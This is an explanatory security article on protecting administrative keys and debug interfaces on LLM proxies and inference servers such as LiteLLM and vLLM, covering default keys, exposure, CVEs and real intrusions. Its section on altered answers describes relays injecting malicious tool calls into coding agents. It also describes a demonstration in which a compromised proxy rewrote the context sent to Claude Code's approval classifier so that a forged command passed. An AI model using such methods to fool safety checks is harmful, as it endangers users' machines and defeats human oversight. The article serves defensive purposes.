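# Securing administrative keys and debug interfaces on LLM proxies and model servers

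## The parts of a model-serving platform and who should reach them

A model-serving platform is the software through which an organisation's applications reach large language models (LLMs). An LLM proxy, or AI gateway, sits between the applications and outside providers such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It holds the organisation's keys to those providers and gives each application its own key. An inference server loads a model onto the organisation's own hardware and answers requests to it. Both programs accept prompts from applications, as well as commands that create keys, change models or show the program's internal state. Someone who can send those commands may be able to spend the organisation's money, read its credentials or run programs on its machines. Securing the platform largely means letting applications send prompts but not those commands.

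The best-known open-source proxy is LiteLLM, from BerriAI. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, it has 97 million downloads a month (automated builds inflate such counts) and is used by large enterprises and start-ups. vLLM and SGLang are widely used open-source inference servers.

### A request through a proxy

To query a model that an outside provider runs, an application sends the prompt and a client key over HTTP to the proxy. LiteLLM's proxy listens on port 4000 (a port is a numbered entrance at a machine's network address). The client key, known in LiteLLM as a "virtual key", is a credential meant only for model requests.

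According to LiteLLM's *Life of a Request*, the proxy first looks for the key in a cache and, if it isn't there, in a PostgreSQL database that also holds teams and spending. It checks that the key is valid and within its budget, then applies rate limits for the key, its user, its team and the whole server. A router picks one of the deployments that serve the requested model. If that deployment fails, the router tries another, and it can fall back to a different group of models. The proxy then translates the request into the provider's format and sends it on. After returning the answer to the application, it records the cost in the background.

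The proxy calls the provider with a provider key, not the client key, and the provider bills the organisation under that provider key. Administrators can supply provider keys as environment variables or paste them into the proxy's web dashboard. LiteLLM's *Quickstart* explains that the proxy encrypts keys entered in the dashboard with another secret, the salt key. A single prompt can therefore depend on a client key, a database password, a salt key and a provider key, of which the application holds only the client key. The provider cannot tell from the provider key which application is calling. LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* describes an option, off by default, that sends the provider a hash of the client key so that it can trace abuse to one key.

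The administrative key, which LiteLLM calls the master key, normally stays off this path. Operators use it to create client keys and do everything else on the management side, and LiteLLM advises them to treat it like a root password. LiteLLM can run without a database, but client keys then do not work, so every application has to send the master key with its prompts. The budget check also stops working because the proxy cannot load its running total, so a proxy with a $100 limit keeps serving requests after spending passes $100. Engineers call this failing open, which means granting access when a check is missing or cannot finish.

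### A request to a self-hosted server

A request to a model on the organisation's own hardware takes a shorter route. The application sends its prompt to the inference server, with an API key if one is set. In vLLM the key is optional and has no budget or role attached. According to vLLM's *Security*, the server checks the key only on URL paths that begin with one of four prefixes, including the one for chat requests. Other paths respond without a key, and some of them also run the model. Red Hat offers a server built on vLLM, and its *Configuring API key authentication* describes such a key as basic protection, not a comprehensive security solution.

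Running a model on vLLM requires no provider key because there is no outside provider. If the model is too large for one machine, vLLM spreads it over several, and the traffic between them is insecure by default. PyTorch, the library vLLM uses for this traffic, sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere without checks, so only the surrounding network keeps strangers out.

Many organisations join the two paths by listing a self-hosted inference server among the proxy's deployments. The proxy then holds that server's key much as it holds a provider key, and applications use one address and one client key. They can still bypass the proxy and its budgets and logs if the inference server accepts connections from their part of the network.

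### Three interfaces on one port

A route is a path at the server's address, together with the operation it triggers. The routes on these programs fall into three groups by purpose.

| Interface | Everyday operations | Who should reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Send a chat request; compute an embedding (a numerical representation of a text); list the available models | Applications |
| Management | Create or block a client key; add a team and read its spending; add a model or change its weights | Platform administrators and their deployment tools |
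| Debug | Read the server's detailed configuration; clear a cache; record a performance profile | Developers, on a machine that serves no production traffic |

Management and debugging overlap on inference servers, where an administrator scaling a cluster and a developer diagnosing a fault may use the same control. It is more important to separate client requests from everything else.

Makers of network equipment have long used hardware to separate administrative access from ordinary traffic. *Mitigating the Risk from Internet-Exposed Management Interfaces*, a 2023 directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers routers, firewalls and similar devices. It defines a networked management interface as a dedicated interface meant exclusively for authorised users doing administrative work. CISA noted that most such interfaces belong on separate physical connections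 or management networks. An LLM proxy's management interface is rarely dedicated in this sense, because it usually shares a process and a port with the chat route.

Administrative routes seem to share a server with model traffic mainly for convenience. Both sides of a proxy need the same database of keys, teams and spending, and a single container starts with one command. On an inference server, the control routes have to act on the running engine, and the easiest place to put them is the HTTP server already attached to it. In *Announcing Componentized Deployments*, an account of the drawbacks, LiteLLM engineer Kortam (2026) concedes that the proxy's container does "2 very different things". It passes on model traffic with a few milliseconds of delay, and it runs a management service whose reports can scan millions of rows. In one incident, a customer's dashboard requested two years of usage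 data. The calculation blocked the shared process for so long that it stopped answering health checks, and Kubernetes, which supervises the containers, shut down the container that was also carrying prompts.

Kortam's remedy is an experimental version with separate services for model traffic (port 4000), management (4001) and the dashboard (3000). The single container remains the supported default. The split version has an optional shared entry point that puts all three services behind one host name and sends every path it does not recognise to the management service. Splitting the services solves the reliability problem, but with this entry point anyone who can reach the chat route can still reach the route that creates keys, unless the operator changes the routing. Operators can also switch off a LiteLLM instance's management routes or its model routes, both of which are on by default.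 According to LiteLLM's *Control Plane for Multi-region Architecture (Enterprise)*, switching off either set requires the paid edition.

### What a key proves

Because everything is on one port, the key check has to distinguish applications from administrators. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. LiteLLM authenticates a caller by finding the client key in its database, then authorises the request by comparing the requested model with the key's list of permitted models. On management routes, authorisation depends on the role of the user who owns the key, so two keys that look alike can have very different powers.

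A server can authenticate callers properly but fail to check what they are authorised to do. LiteLLM had two routes for testing connections to servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which models and agents call outside tools. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that the routes required a valid key but did not check the caller's role. Anyone with a low-privilege key could therefore run commands on the proxy's machine (remote code execution). BerriAI fixed this in version 1.83.7 by restricting the routes to administrators.

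*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies that a server should return HTTP code 401 when a key is invalid and 403 when the key is valid but lacks the necessary privileges. However, Red Hat documents a 403 for an invalid key, so a tester who receives a 403 cannot conclude that the server recognised the key.

Client keys, administrative keys and most provider keys are bearer tokens, which Jones and Hardt define as tokens that anyone holding them can use in the same way as any other holder. The caller only has to present the string, so a copy from a log file or an old laptop works as well as the original, and the server records the thief's requests under the owner's name. Their standard therefore requires encrypted connections and discourages putting tokens in web addresses, which servers are likely to log. LiteLLM's master key needs particular care, because by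 default it is also the password to the dashboard.

### Listening addresses and exposure

A stolen key is useful only to someone who can connect to a server that accepts it, and who can connect depends first on the address the server listens on. A server listening on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. SGLang listens there by default. It has separate options for a client key and an administrative key, but both are initially unset, so the loopback address is its only protection until the operator sets them.

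LiteLLM listens on 0.0.0.0 by default, according to its *CLI Arguments*, which means it accepts connections on every network interface the machine has. Other machines on the same network can often reach it, and firewalls and routing determine whether the internet can too. Some programs also open ports that the operator never asked for. For example, vLLM can start a PyTorch service for internal coordination that listens on all interfaces, even when vLLM runs on a single machine.

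Operators often put a web server such as nginx in front of the inference server as a reverse proxy, which takes outside connections and forwards them. The vLLM developers recommend one that forwards only an explicit list of paths and blocks the rest. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, the guidance for another inference server, recommends a reverse proxy for encryption and user authorisation. Callers can bypass the reverse proxy if the inference server also listens on all interfaces and no firewall covers its port. A reverse proxy that forwards every path passes on management requests along with the prompts, even to a server that listens only on loopback.

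Inside a container, the loopback address refers to the container itself, so a server there usually listens on all of the container's interfaces, and its exposure depends on how the operator publishes the port on the host machine. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* describes publishing as "insecure by default" because, unless the operator names an address, Docker opens the port on all the host's addresses and adds a matching firewall rule. Putting 127.0.0.1 before the port number limits access to the host, although in releases before 28.0.0 other machines on the same local network segment could still reach the port. The LiteLLM quickstart includes a command that publishes port 4000 with no address. Anyone who runs it on a machine with a public address and no firewall blocking the port exposes everything on that port to the internet.

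An interface is exposed when someone who was not meant to reach it can do so, even if it requires a key. Interfaces with working key checks count because keys leak and checks have faults. Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai found that attackers could exploit the LiteLLM tool-server flaw without a key by combining it with BadHost, a flaw in the underlying web framework. Help Net Security reported no confirmation that attackers had done so. Where the network blocked strangers from the affected routes, the proxy did not rely on the key check alone for protection.

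The definition also covers insiders. Neither a developer with a client key nor a compromised application should be able to reach the management interface. By that definition, a default LiteLLM installation exposes its management interface to every application that uses it. This is much less urgent than exposure to the whole internet, but it leaves the proxy's own checks as the only barrier.

### CVE numbers, severity scores and the KEV list

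Publicly disclosed software flaws receive CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers, made up of a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2026-42271. Many also have a severity score, usually on the 0-to-10 CVSS scale, which rates how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage would follow. The usual base score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. Since 2021, CISA has listed flaws known to have been exploited in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. It added the LiteLLM flaw in June 2026, about two months after the flaw was disclosed, and gave federal civilian agencies until 22 June to deal with it.

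CISA has since moved further from severity scores with a new directive that puts real-world risk ahead of CVSS, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. Urgency now depends on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, and how much control the attacker gains. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, agencies must fix the worst cases within three days and check whether an intruder got in before the patch. These deadlines apply from about 7 December 2026.

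Only federal civilian agencies have to comply, and patching is slow elsewhere. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon figures showing that organisations fully fixed 26 per cent of the vulnerabilities in the catalogue in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The catalogue also covers only flaws that have a CVE number. A management port that an operator exposes by mistake has none, so a scanner that only compares software versions with the catalogue will miss it.

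## What an administrative key on an LLM proxy allows

An administrative key on an LLM proxy lets its holder change the rules that govern every application's access to models. On LiteLLM, the master key can create other keys, lift budgets, redirect traffic and load code. An intruder can use these permissions to capture provider keys or alter the answers that applications receive. The damage is greatest once the intruder runs programs on the proxy's machine, because the proxy's rules don't apply there. An organisation that has lost a key has to work out how far the intruder got, because each stage of the intrusion needs a different repair.

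### Powers that come with the key

The table below compares the master key with a client key whose owner has LiteLLM's ordinary role, "internal user". It draws on LiteLLM's *Role-based Access Controls (RBAC)* and, for code and tool servers, on *Breaking LiteLLM*, a study of the proxy by the security company Obsidian Security. A guardrail is a check that the proxy runs on prompts or answers, for example to block personal data. A callback is a function that the proxy calls at set points in each request, usually for logging.

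| Action | Ordinary client key | Master key |
|---|---|---|
| Call models | Models on the key's list, within its budget | Any model on the proxy |
| Create and delete keys | The owner's own, where team settings allow | Anyone's |
| Add users and assign roles | No | Yes |
| Change budgets and rate limits | No | For any user or team |
| Read spending and logs | The owner's own spending | All spending, and any prompts the logs keep |
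| Change where a model's requests go | No | Yes |
| Install guardrail code | No | Yes, as Python that the proxy runs |
| Set callbacks | No | Choose callbacks for a team; new callback code goes in through the server's configuration file |
| Register tool servers that run on the proxy's machine | No | Yes |

A client key can also have the powers in the right-hand column, because its access to management routes depends on its owner's role. Losing a proxy administrator's key is nearly as bad as losing the master key. In LiteLLM, a key that an administrator creates without naming an owner inherits no management powers. The dangerous keys are therefore those that administrators create for themselves, perhaps for a script on a laptop. Administrators can restrict such a key to a list of routes, which the proxy enforces even for them.

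LiteLLM also has intermediate roles. A "proxy admin viewer" can see every key and all spending but is not supposed to change anything, which suits auditors. The paid edition adds administrators for a single organisation or team. A team administrator cannot change even the team's own budget unless a proxy administrator allows it.

The master key overrides all these divisions and is not tied to any one person. LiteLLM's *Security Best Practices* warns that, under the default dashboard login, everyone who has ever read the proxy's environment can keep signing in as an administrator. The audit log cannot attribute their changes to a person, so if someone misuses the key, investigators may see which settings changed but have to find out by other means who changed them.

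### Redirected traffic and captured keys

Each deployment on the proxy combines a model name with a server's address and the credential for that server. Administrators need to edit the address because the addresses of self-hosted inference servers change. An intruder with the master key can edit it too, and point a model name at their own server. Prompts for that model then go to the intruder, along with the provider key if it is still in the deployment. If the intruder's server forwards each prompt to the real provider and returns the answer, the only sign in the applications may be a slight delay.

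Attackers have tried to use the proxy's outgoing connections in this way. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes requests that Zenity's researchers captured. The attackers targeted a test that administrators use to check a deployment, and tried to make the proxy send its own master key to a server set up to collect it. Each source address appeared on only one day and typically sent exactly 159 requests, which suggests a script. The captured requests do not show how often real proxies gave up a key.

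Changing other settings can expose secrets that the dashboard never displays. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes a test of LiteLLM 1.74.0 with a file of secrets on its disk. After one configuration change, the proxy returned the whole file to a caller who presented no key. Such a file may hold provider keys, the master key and AWS credentials. The researchers made the change from a read-only account, which the proxy should have prevented, but an administrator could make the same change without exploiting that flaw.

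### Altered answers

Encryption does not stop a proxy from changing an answer. The application has one encrypted connection to the proxy and the proxy has another to the provider, so the proxy handles prompts and answers as plain text. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026), no mechanism lets a client verify that what it received matches what the model produced.

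This matters most for agents, which are programs that act on a model's answers. The model returns tool calls, which are structured instructions such as to run a command or install a package, and software on the user's machine carries them out. If someone changes a tool call in transit but keeps its format valid, the software runs the changed version.

Help Net Security reported on a test of 28 paid and 400 free routing services, which resell or relay access to models. One paid and eight free services inserted malicious code into tool calls. One service changed its instructions only after 50 requests, and another targeted only sessions that ran commands without asking the user, so a short test would have missed both. The results show that some operators in the same technical position as an intruder on a company's own proxy already alter answers. They do not measure how often intruders do so,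 because outsiders ran the services tested.

Obsidian Security demonstrated the attack on a LiteLLM proxy. Its researchers chained three flaws, which BerriAI had fully fixed by version 1.83.14, to run code on the server. They then installed a callback that received every request and answer. A developer was connected through the proxy using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a mode where an automatic classifier approves tool calls in place of the developer.

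The developer typed "hello". The proxy forwarded the prompt to the provider, but the callback replaced the answer with a tool call of the attackers' choosing. Claude Code then sent the call to the classifier for a safety check. This request also went through the proxy, where the callback rewrote its context so that the action appeared permitted. Claude Code ran the command, which gave the attackers a command line on the developer's computer. The callback then removed traces of the forged call from the next request to the provider.

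The demonstration depended on automatic approval. A developer who approved each command could have noticed one that had nothing to do with "hello". In another part of the study that Help Net Security covered, the researchers ran deliberately weak relays and observed 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passing through them. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking. The share could be lower elsewhere, since people whose traffic passes through unknown relays may be less careful than most.

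An ordinary approval classifier offers little protection because it relies on the connection the attacker controls. A check that runs on the developer's machine, or reaches its model by another path, would not have this weakness. The attack would not have appeared on the LiteLLM dashboard either, because the dashboard does not list callbacks from the configuration file.

Obsidian's researchers used a callback because it was convenient. An intruder with only the master key could alter answers by redirecting a deployment to a server that generates its own responses.

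### Running code on the proxy's machine

LiteLLM can act as a gateway to MCP tools as well as to models. Some tool servers run elsewhere on the network, while others are programs that the proxy starts on its own machine. Only administrators may register local servers, and LiteLLM restricts which commands can start them. Obsidian Security found that an administrator on version 1.88.0 could still run arbitrary commands through this feature, with full privileges inside the proxy's runtime. Obsidian calls this a trade-off rather than a bug, because the feature is meant to start programs, and advises operators to treat the administrator role as access to the host.

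On such a version, an attacker with a stolen master key can therefore get into the machine without exploiting a software flaw. Any further damage depends on what the machine stores and which other systems it can reach.

The easiest secrets to reach are in the environment variables, the settings that a program receives when it starts. On a LiteLLM server, these commonly include the master key, the salt key, the database address with its password, and any provider keys that administrators set there. The proxy needs these values to work, so code that runs with the proxy's privileges can generally read them too.

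An intruder with the database password can bypass the proxy and its roles to read the records. LiteLLM encrypts provider credentials in the database, but not the logs of requests and answers, the audit log, or data about users and teams. Cached prompts and answers are also in plain text, whether on disk or on a separate server. Operators can store less of this material by turning off the spending logs.

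The machine may also have a cloud identity. Programs on a cloud virtual machine can often get temporary credentials by querying an internal address called a metadata service. These credentials carry whatever permissions the operator gave the machine, which may include access to storage or other models unrelated to the proxy.

An intruder may be able to get the machine's cloud credentials without running code, by making the proxy query the cloud provider's metadata service. Escape, a security-testing company, reports that forged requests through LiteLLM reach this service on any AWS, Google Cloud or Azure deployment. That is probably too broad, because Google and Azure require a special header on these requests and AWS customers can require a session token. One of the weaknesses Escape found requires administrative access and bypasses a block that BerriAI had added after an earlier report.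 Operators can limit the damage by giving the proxy's machine few cloud permissions.

An attack on LiteLLM's developers in October 2026 shows how much an intruder can reach with a single administrative key. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, the intruder used a leaked master key to a separate product, the experimental LiteLLM Agent Platform. The platform held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the LiteLLM organisation, which the intruder used to publish a malicious LiteLLM release. About four and a half hours later, the intruder was testing AWS credentials stolen from users to see which models they could call.

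### The salt key and encrypted provider keys

Despite its name, LiteLLM's salt key is an encryption key that protects provider keys entered in the dashboard. A salt in cryptography is normally a random value that need not be secret.

LiteLLM hashes the salt key with SHA-256 to get a 256-bit key, then uses that key to encrypt and decrypt each credential with a standard method called SecretBox. SecretBox also detects tampering, so someone without the key cannot read a stored credential or alter it unnoticed. Hashing does not protect a weak salt key, because SHA-256 is fast enough that someone with a copy of the database could try large numbers of likely salt keys on their own computer.

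The proxy has to decrypt the provider key whenever it loads a deployment, because the provider will not accept an encrypted one. The proxy therefore needs access to the salt key, and an intruder who runs code on the machine can usually take both the salt key and the database password. The intruder can then use them to read and decrypt every provider key in the database. Encryption protects the organisation mainly when someone obtains the database without the salt key, for instance from a lost backup.

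Many installations may have weaker protection than this. LiteLLM's *Rotating the Master Key* explains that if the operator has not set a salt key, the proxy encrypts stored credentials with the master key. A thief who has the master key and a copy of the database can then decrypt the provider keys without running code on the proxy. If the operator had set a separate salt key, the thief would need that key too.

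Client keys are safer at rest because LiteLLM stores only their hashes. When an application presents a key, the proxy hashes it and looks for a match, so it doesn't need to keep the original. A stolen hash does not work as a key, and guessing a long random key from its hash is impractical.

A stolen salt key is hard to replace because LiteLLM cannot re-encrypt existing records under a new one. Administrators have to enter every stored credential again. Re-encryption would not help with copies an intruder has already taken, because a stolen provider key works until the provider revokes it.

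### Microsoft's LiteLLM investigation

In 2026, Microsoft published an account of an intrusion in which attackers went through most of these secrets on a real proxy. The account is based on records of the programs that ran on the machine, so it provides much stronger evidence of what the attackers did there than of how they got in.

Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers "likely" got in by exploiting the exposed LiteLLM service. The evidence is consistent with their using the MCP test-route flaw together with BadHost, the web-framework flaw that can make the route reachable without a valid key. Microsoft observed that the first malicious commands came from the LiteLLM process itself. That rules out some explanations, such as a login to the machine through an unrelated program, but does not identify which flaw the attackers used.

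The later stages are observations:

1. **Credential theft.** The attackers' code searched the proxy's environment for provider keys, the master key, the database connection string and passwords. It sent them out by several methods in turn, in case the network blocked one.
2. **Delivery of further programs.** The proxy process downloaded more software by two separate routes. The attackers gave the files names that resembled ordinary Linux services.
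3. **A survey of the machine.** They checked their privileges, listed open ports and looked for other intruders' software.
4. **Preparation for cryptocurrency mining.** They adjusted the processor for mining and deleted rival miners' scheduled jobs.
5. **Access to the database.** With the stolen connection string, they copied the tables of model settings and client keys from a PostgreSQL database on Azure.
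6. **Lasting access.** They added a login key of their own to a service account, made some files hard to delete and set programs to restart themselves.

The attackers could already run code when they took the master key, so the case does not show what they could have done with that key alone. Microsoft does not report that they used it later or altered any answers. They seem to have wanted credentials and computing power.

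Microsoft lists both provider credentials and client keys as exposed. LiteLLM hashes the client keys in its database, which should have limited the harm, although the same records can reveal which keys exist and who owns them. Provider keys were at greater risk. Those in the environment needed no decryption. The attackers could decrypt those in the database if they had also taken the salt key, which Microsoft does not name among the stolen values, or with the master key alone if this operator had never set a salt key.

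Microsoft also investigated an intrusion into RAGFlow, a platform for searching documents with language models, and found code that copied each new provider key as someone entered it. A team that replaces its provider keys while such code is still running gives the new keys to the attackers too, so it has to clean the machine first.

### A worked example

Suppose a company runs a LiteLLM proxy with accounts at three providers and 40 client keys, one for each application. Each key permits two models and has a budget of $50 a month. The company has set a spending limit of $10,000 a month at each provider, and none of the applications can create more keys.

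| | One client key stolen | Master key stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Most the thief can spend in a month | About $50 | $30,000 |
| Models within reach | 2 | All models at 3 providers |
| Applications whose prompts the thief could read | At most 1 | Up to 40 |
| Keys to replace | 1 client key | The master key, probably 3 provider keys, and any client keys the thief changed |

The first column applies only if the proxy enforces its budget. Spending may slightly exceed $50, because the proxy records costs in the background and several requests can run at once. If nobody notices the theft, the thief gets another $50 when the budget resets. At an average price of $5 per million tokens (the word fragments providers bill for), $50 buys ten million tokens. Help Net Security reports that strangers used ten times as many on a single OpenAI key that researchers leaked on purpose.

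The assumption that applications cannot create keys also matters, because someone who steals an ordinary user's key may be able to create a second one with a new budget. LiteLLM also enforces budgets on users and teams, and a budget at either level would cap the keys' combined spending.

A thief with the master key can raise the client budgets or create a new key without one, so the budgets' $2,000 total (40 × $50) does not limit the loss. The first firm limits are the providers' own, which total $30,000 a month, or 600 times the loss from one client key. If the company had set no limits at the providers, the proxy would not cap the loss.

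Clean-up is also harder after losing the master key than after losing a client key, when the company only has to block the key and give one application a replacement. Changing the master key is not enough, because LiteLLM keeps existing client keys working. The 40 applications can keep running, but so can anyone using a key the thief created. The company also has to compare the keys, users and roles on the proxy with its own records, check where each deployment sends its traffic, and review the guardrails and tool servers.

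If the thief also ran code on the machine, the company has to revoke all three provider keys and the machine's cloud credentials, and change the database password. It should also rebuild the machine before entering new secrets, since a login key like the one in Microsoft's case would still work after all the other changes.

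## How administrative keys become known: defaults, missing keys, logs and leaks

An intruder can gain administrative access to some LiteLLM proxies without effort because the operator kept the example master key from the documentation or never set one. Even a long random key can leak if the proxy writes request headers to a log or someone commits a configuration file to a public repository. The October 2026 attack on LiteLLM's developers began with such a file.

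### The example key

The sample commands in LiteLLM's documentation use `sk-1234` as the master key. According to OffSeq's *LiteLLM (48K stars) ships with master API key sk-1234*, an entry in its threat feed, the same value appeared in version 1.86.0's sample environment file and in the Docker Compose setup. An operator who copied these files and started the proxy got a working installation with a publicly known master key. The proxy did not check for the example key at startup or force the operator to change it later.

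OffSeq describes the key as hardcoded and gives the problem a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. "Hardcoded" is too strong, because it usually means a password built into a program that the customer cannot remove, and here the operator can replace the key by editing one line. The score fits an installation that still uses the original key, but setting a different master key removes the problem.

Other LiteLLM defaults increase the risk from the example key. A stranger can use it to sign in to the dashboard. If the operator has set no salt key, the stranger can also use it to decrypt provider keys from a copy of the database. Someone who follows the quickstart on a cloud server with no firewall may also expose the proxy to the public internet.

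Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports, citing the cloud-security company Wiz, that in September 2026 LiteLLM still shipped with the example key on installations through Docker Compose and pip (Python's package installer), and that the quickstart guides used it throughout. A fixed key is convenient in a guide because readers can paste the commands without substituting their own. A safer design would generate a random key at first start and show it to the operator once. Operators can get much the same protection from a deployment script that creates the key and stops if it finds the example key.

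### No key at all

LiteLLM enforces authentication only when the operator has configured a master key, as Zenity Labs explains. Some operators omit the key on purpose, for a quick trial on a laptop. It can also be missing by accident, if a variable name is misspelt or the deployment tool fails to supply the secret. The proxy then accepts the keys that applications send without checking them, so the applications keep working as usual.

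Zenity Labs tested this by sending a request to an administrative route on real proxies. When a proxy had no master key, the request succeeded with a random key and with no key at all. When the master key was the example key, the request succeeded with that key.

When LiteLLM skipped authentication, it gave every caller its highest role, proxy administrator. Its management routes depend on the caller's role, so it had to assign one, but it could have assigned one with fewer permissions. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), an account of Wiz's research on LiteLLM, lists this among the faults that Wiz reported to the developers. The choice makes sense on a laptop, where the only caller is the developer who wants to configure the proxy. On a server, it means that LiteLLM fails open, because leaving out one setting makes every caller an administrator. SGLang also starts without keys, but by default it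 listens only on the loopback interface, which keeps other machines out. LiteLLM has no such default.

BerriAI changed the behaviour when it fixed a separate flaw, CVE-2026-59821. Expert Insights says that fix came in version 1.82.0, in February 2026. The flaw concerned guardrails written in Python. LiteLLM restricted what a guardrail's code could do on the route for testing it, but the route for registering it ran the code immediately and without those restrictions. Only administrators could register a guardrail, but a proxy without a master key treated every caller as an administrator. A stranger could therefore run programs as root, the most privileged user, inside the proxy's container.

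The anonymous administrator role never received its own CVE number, so a scanner that matches software versions against CVE records may report the guardrail flaw but miss this one. Even after updating, the operator still has to set the missing key before the proxy can distinguish the operator's applications from other clients. The start script should exit without launching the proxy if the key variable is empty.

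Wiz also found that, even after the update, LiteLLM administrators can create routes that forward requests to any address, including the cloud metadata service. Expert Insights reports that because LiteLLM forwards headers, these routes can get past even the session token that AWS customers can require for that service. LiteLLM considers this intended behavior because it trusts administrators, but that reasoning holds only if the operator chose those administrators. Operators can block the container's access to the metadata service.

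### How many public proxies were open

In February 2026, Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM instances reachable from the internet. Shriki reports that 9.6 per cent of them accepted the example key or required no authentication. According to Expert Insights, that figure represents 294 instances that accepted the example key, including 191 that required no key.

Of the 294 proxies that accepted the example key, 191 checked no keys and would have accepted any string. The other 103 did check keys and had the example as their master key.

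| Response to the scan | Instances | Share of 3,074 |
|---|---|---|
| Required no key | 191 | 6.2% |
| Required a key and accepted the example | 103 | 3.4% |
| Refused the example | 2,780 | 90.4% |

Expert Insights accurately introduces the result as nearly one in ten public instances accepting the default key, but this wording obscures the main fault, which is that 65 per cent of those instances had no key set. A campaign that only urged operators to replace the example key would have missed about two-thirds of the open proxies.

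Updating to version 1.82.0 takes the administrator role away from anonymous callers on a proxy without a master key, but it doesn't change the caller's role on a proxy with the example key, because the example is a valid master key in any version. The update closes the guardrail flaw, but Obsidian Security found that administrators could still run commands through local tool servers. Operators of those 103 proxies had to replace the key to keep strangers off the machine, and then look for any client keys that strangers had already created.

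The figures cover only proxies that were reachable from the public internet. Wiz estimates that LiteLLM is present in about a third of cloud environments, and many of those installations are presumably on private networks. It is unclear from the scan whether the example key is more common there, perhaps because operators feel safer behind a firewall, or less common, perhaps because the public sample includes more abandoned trials.

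The harm that the 294 open proxies could have caused is also hard to estimate. Some may have been trials with no provider keys in them. Others may have been honeypots, since security companies, including Wiz, run decoy LiteLLM servers, and a decoy that accepts the example key attracts more visitors. One organisation may have run several of the instances. These possibilities suggest that fewer than 294 organisations had carelessly exposed anything valuable. However, Wiz counted only instances that accepted this one key, and Zenity's researchers saw attackers try other stock values, so more proxies probably had a guessable master key than the scan found.

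The scan dates from the month of the fix, so it does not show how many operators have since updated or changed their keys. It also does not show how many of the 294 proxies attackers had already broken into.

### Keys in logs and error records

A client sends its key with every request, normally in the HTTP Authorization header. Any component that records whole requests therefore records keys, even if its developers only wanted to measure traffic or diagnose faults.

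In an incident report on 18 March 2026, LiteLLM said its guardrail logging could record keys in plain text. An operator can write a custom guardrail as a function. The proxy passes the function a data structure that describes the request, and logs what the function returns. Some guardrails returned the entire structure, which could include the request's original headers and the key in them. The headers were in a part named "secret_fields", but the logging code copied that part along with the rest.

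The keys could then reach the spending log in the dashboard, where administrators with access to that log could read them. They could also reach traces, which are records of a request's path through several programs, made using the OpenTelemetry standard. Organisations usually collect traces in a separate system, and everyone with access to that system could read the keys. Developers who have no reason to use the proxy's management interface often need traces for their ordinary work, so the traces probably exposed the keys to more people than the spending log did.

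The fault also undid the benefit of storing client keys only as hashes, because a log that records the Authorization header stores the original keys in plain text. The spending log stores them in the same database as the hashes.

Most of the keys exposed this way would have been client keys, because most requests that pass through a guardrail come from applications. A master key could appear if an administrator used it to try out a model, or if the proxy ran without a database, because every application then has to send the master key. A proxy without a database stores no spending log, but it can still produce traces. Operators should keep the master key out of model requests anyway, and doing so would have kept it out of these records.

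LiteLLM rated the incident as high severity, marked it as resolved and listed its duration as unknown. Without a start date, an operator cannot rely on replacing only the keys from a certain week. Correcting the logging code also does not remove old log entries, including any copied to backups or an outside monitoring service. The report shows that keys could leak this way, but not that anyone took one.

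LiteLLM had leaked credentials in similar ways before. An advisory from the security company Aikido (2025) describes a fault in versions 1.34.2 to 1.71.1 that sent AWS credentials in plain text to Langfuse, a service for logging model requests, whenever the proxy called a model on Amazon's Bedrock platform. The fault exposed cloud credentials rather than the master key, but the mechanism was much the same because the proxy sent more information about a request than the recipient needed.

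Status pages can leak keys too. Operators use LiteLLM's health route to check that the proxy's models respond. According to Zero Day Initiative's *LiteLLM Information health API_KEY Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), the route disclosed stored credentials to authenticated callers. BerriAI fixed it in version 1.63.14. The last few characters of a credential are normally enough for someone debugging a failed connection to identify which one the proxy used.

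Error records are a particular risk because developers tend to save as much as they can about a failure. LiteLLM's router records each failed call to a provider before trying again. In August 2026, a developer added a line that passed these records through an existing credential-masking function. The function copied each record, but the records contained a reference back to the list that held them, so the list roughly doubled in size with every retry. For one customer, whose provider kept failing while its Redis cache was unreachable, the proxy also wrote the growing list to its log on every request. LiteLLM reports that one process reached 61 gigabytes of memory and that the customer's servers returned thousands of errors to applications. BerriAI fixed the fault in version 1.100.1.

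That outage shows how hard it is to remove secrets from a complicated record after the program has put them there, though it is no reason to stop masking. It is generally safer to choose in advance which fields to log, such as the time, the model, the cost and an identifier for the key. Headers not on that list stay out of the log, even if a later version of the program adds them to the request structure. Operators who have to log whole requests, for example to investigate abuse, should restrict access to those logs as tightly as access to the keys.

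### Deleting a leaked key and revoking it

If someone commits a key to a public repository, revoking it stops every copy from working, because the server no longer accepts the key. Removing the file, which is the natural reaction, deletes only one copy.

Deletion is especially unreliable with Git, the system that most software projects use to track changes. A new commit that removes the file leaves the old version in the project's history. A developer can force-push, which replaces the history on the server with one that lacks the commit containing the key. But anyone who downloaded the repository before then still has the key, and a hosting service such as GitHub may still show the old commit to people who know its identifier.

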